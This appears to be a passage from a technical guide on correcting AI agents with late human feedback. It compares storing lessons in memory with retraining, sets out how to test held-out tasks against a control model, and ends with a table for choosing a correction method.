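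Memory also leaves the model's underlying tendency unchanged. If the search fails, or someone uses the model without the memory, the time-zone fault returns. Storing a lesson doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change, since the agents in the simulated wholesale business sometimes wrote down the cause of a problem and did nothing about it.

### Testing whether the verdict changed behaviour

A model that no longer makes the mistake on the original task may have memorised the answer, or ordinary training may have removed the mistake without the verdict. To check for memorisation, the engineers need new tasks that are likely to produce the same kind of mistake. To check the effect of ordinary training, they need a copy of the model trained without the verdict.

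For the software example, they could write tasks about calendars, payroll and server logs that all require saving times, and keep these out of training. They would then train two copies from the same checkpoint, with the same fresh data and number of updates. Both would see the old software task, but only one would get the late verdict on it. For a memory, they would compare the same model with and without the new rule.

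The number of tasks needed depends on how common the fault is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 40% to 20%, the engineers would need about 80 tasks for each copy. For a fall from 10% to 5%, they would need about 430. They also need a way to detect the fault immediately, or the test will take another three weeks. They should not use the reward model that trained the policy to judge the results. Testing both copies on unrelated tasks would show whether the correction had harmed anything else.

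Lin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. They compared their policy with one that differed only in that its records were fixed, and actually ran both policies' proposals on held-out tasks. The policy with updated records did better in 74.2% of cases.

How quickly a model responds to feedback also matters. Bang and colleagues define correction lag as the time from feedback to a consistent change in behaviour, and post-feedback performance as accuracy on questions that need the same correction. Their test questions share little wording with the feedback, so a model can't pass by matching words. Averaged over three sets of questions, storing feedback in memory raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.3% with very little lag, while retraining raised it from 52.5% to 57.3% and took longer. Shortening the training made the results worse. Memory may have less of an advantage in software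 tasks, because these were factual questions where the main difficulty is finding the right stored answer.

### Which use to choose

A team can store a rule and also train the model, for example by putting the time-zone lesson in memory on day 21 and removing it once a retrained model passes the held-out tasks without it. The best way to train depends mainly on how far the policy has changed, how many verdicts there are, and whether anyone knows which step was at fault.

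| Drift since the action | Verdicts | Faulty step | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Any number | Known or unknown | Reweight the old actions |
| Large | A few | Known | Run the task again with a test for the fault; train on a corrected answer if the policy nearly always fails |
| Large | A few | Unknown, but a test can detect the fault | Run the whole task again |
| Large | A few | Unknown, and no test exists | Store a cautious warning in memory and ask the reviewer for an explanation |
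| Large | About 100 to 1,000 | Known or unknown | Put the verdicts in a reward model's prompt and check its scores on current work |
| Large | Thousands | Known or unknown | Fine-tune a reward model on the written verdicts and keep checking it |
| Model replaced | A few | Known | Store the lesson now, test the new model for the fault, and train on a corrected answer if it has it |
| Model replaced | Hundreds or more | Known or unknown | Use the old work and verdicts, as text, to build a reward model for the new policy |
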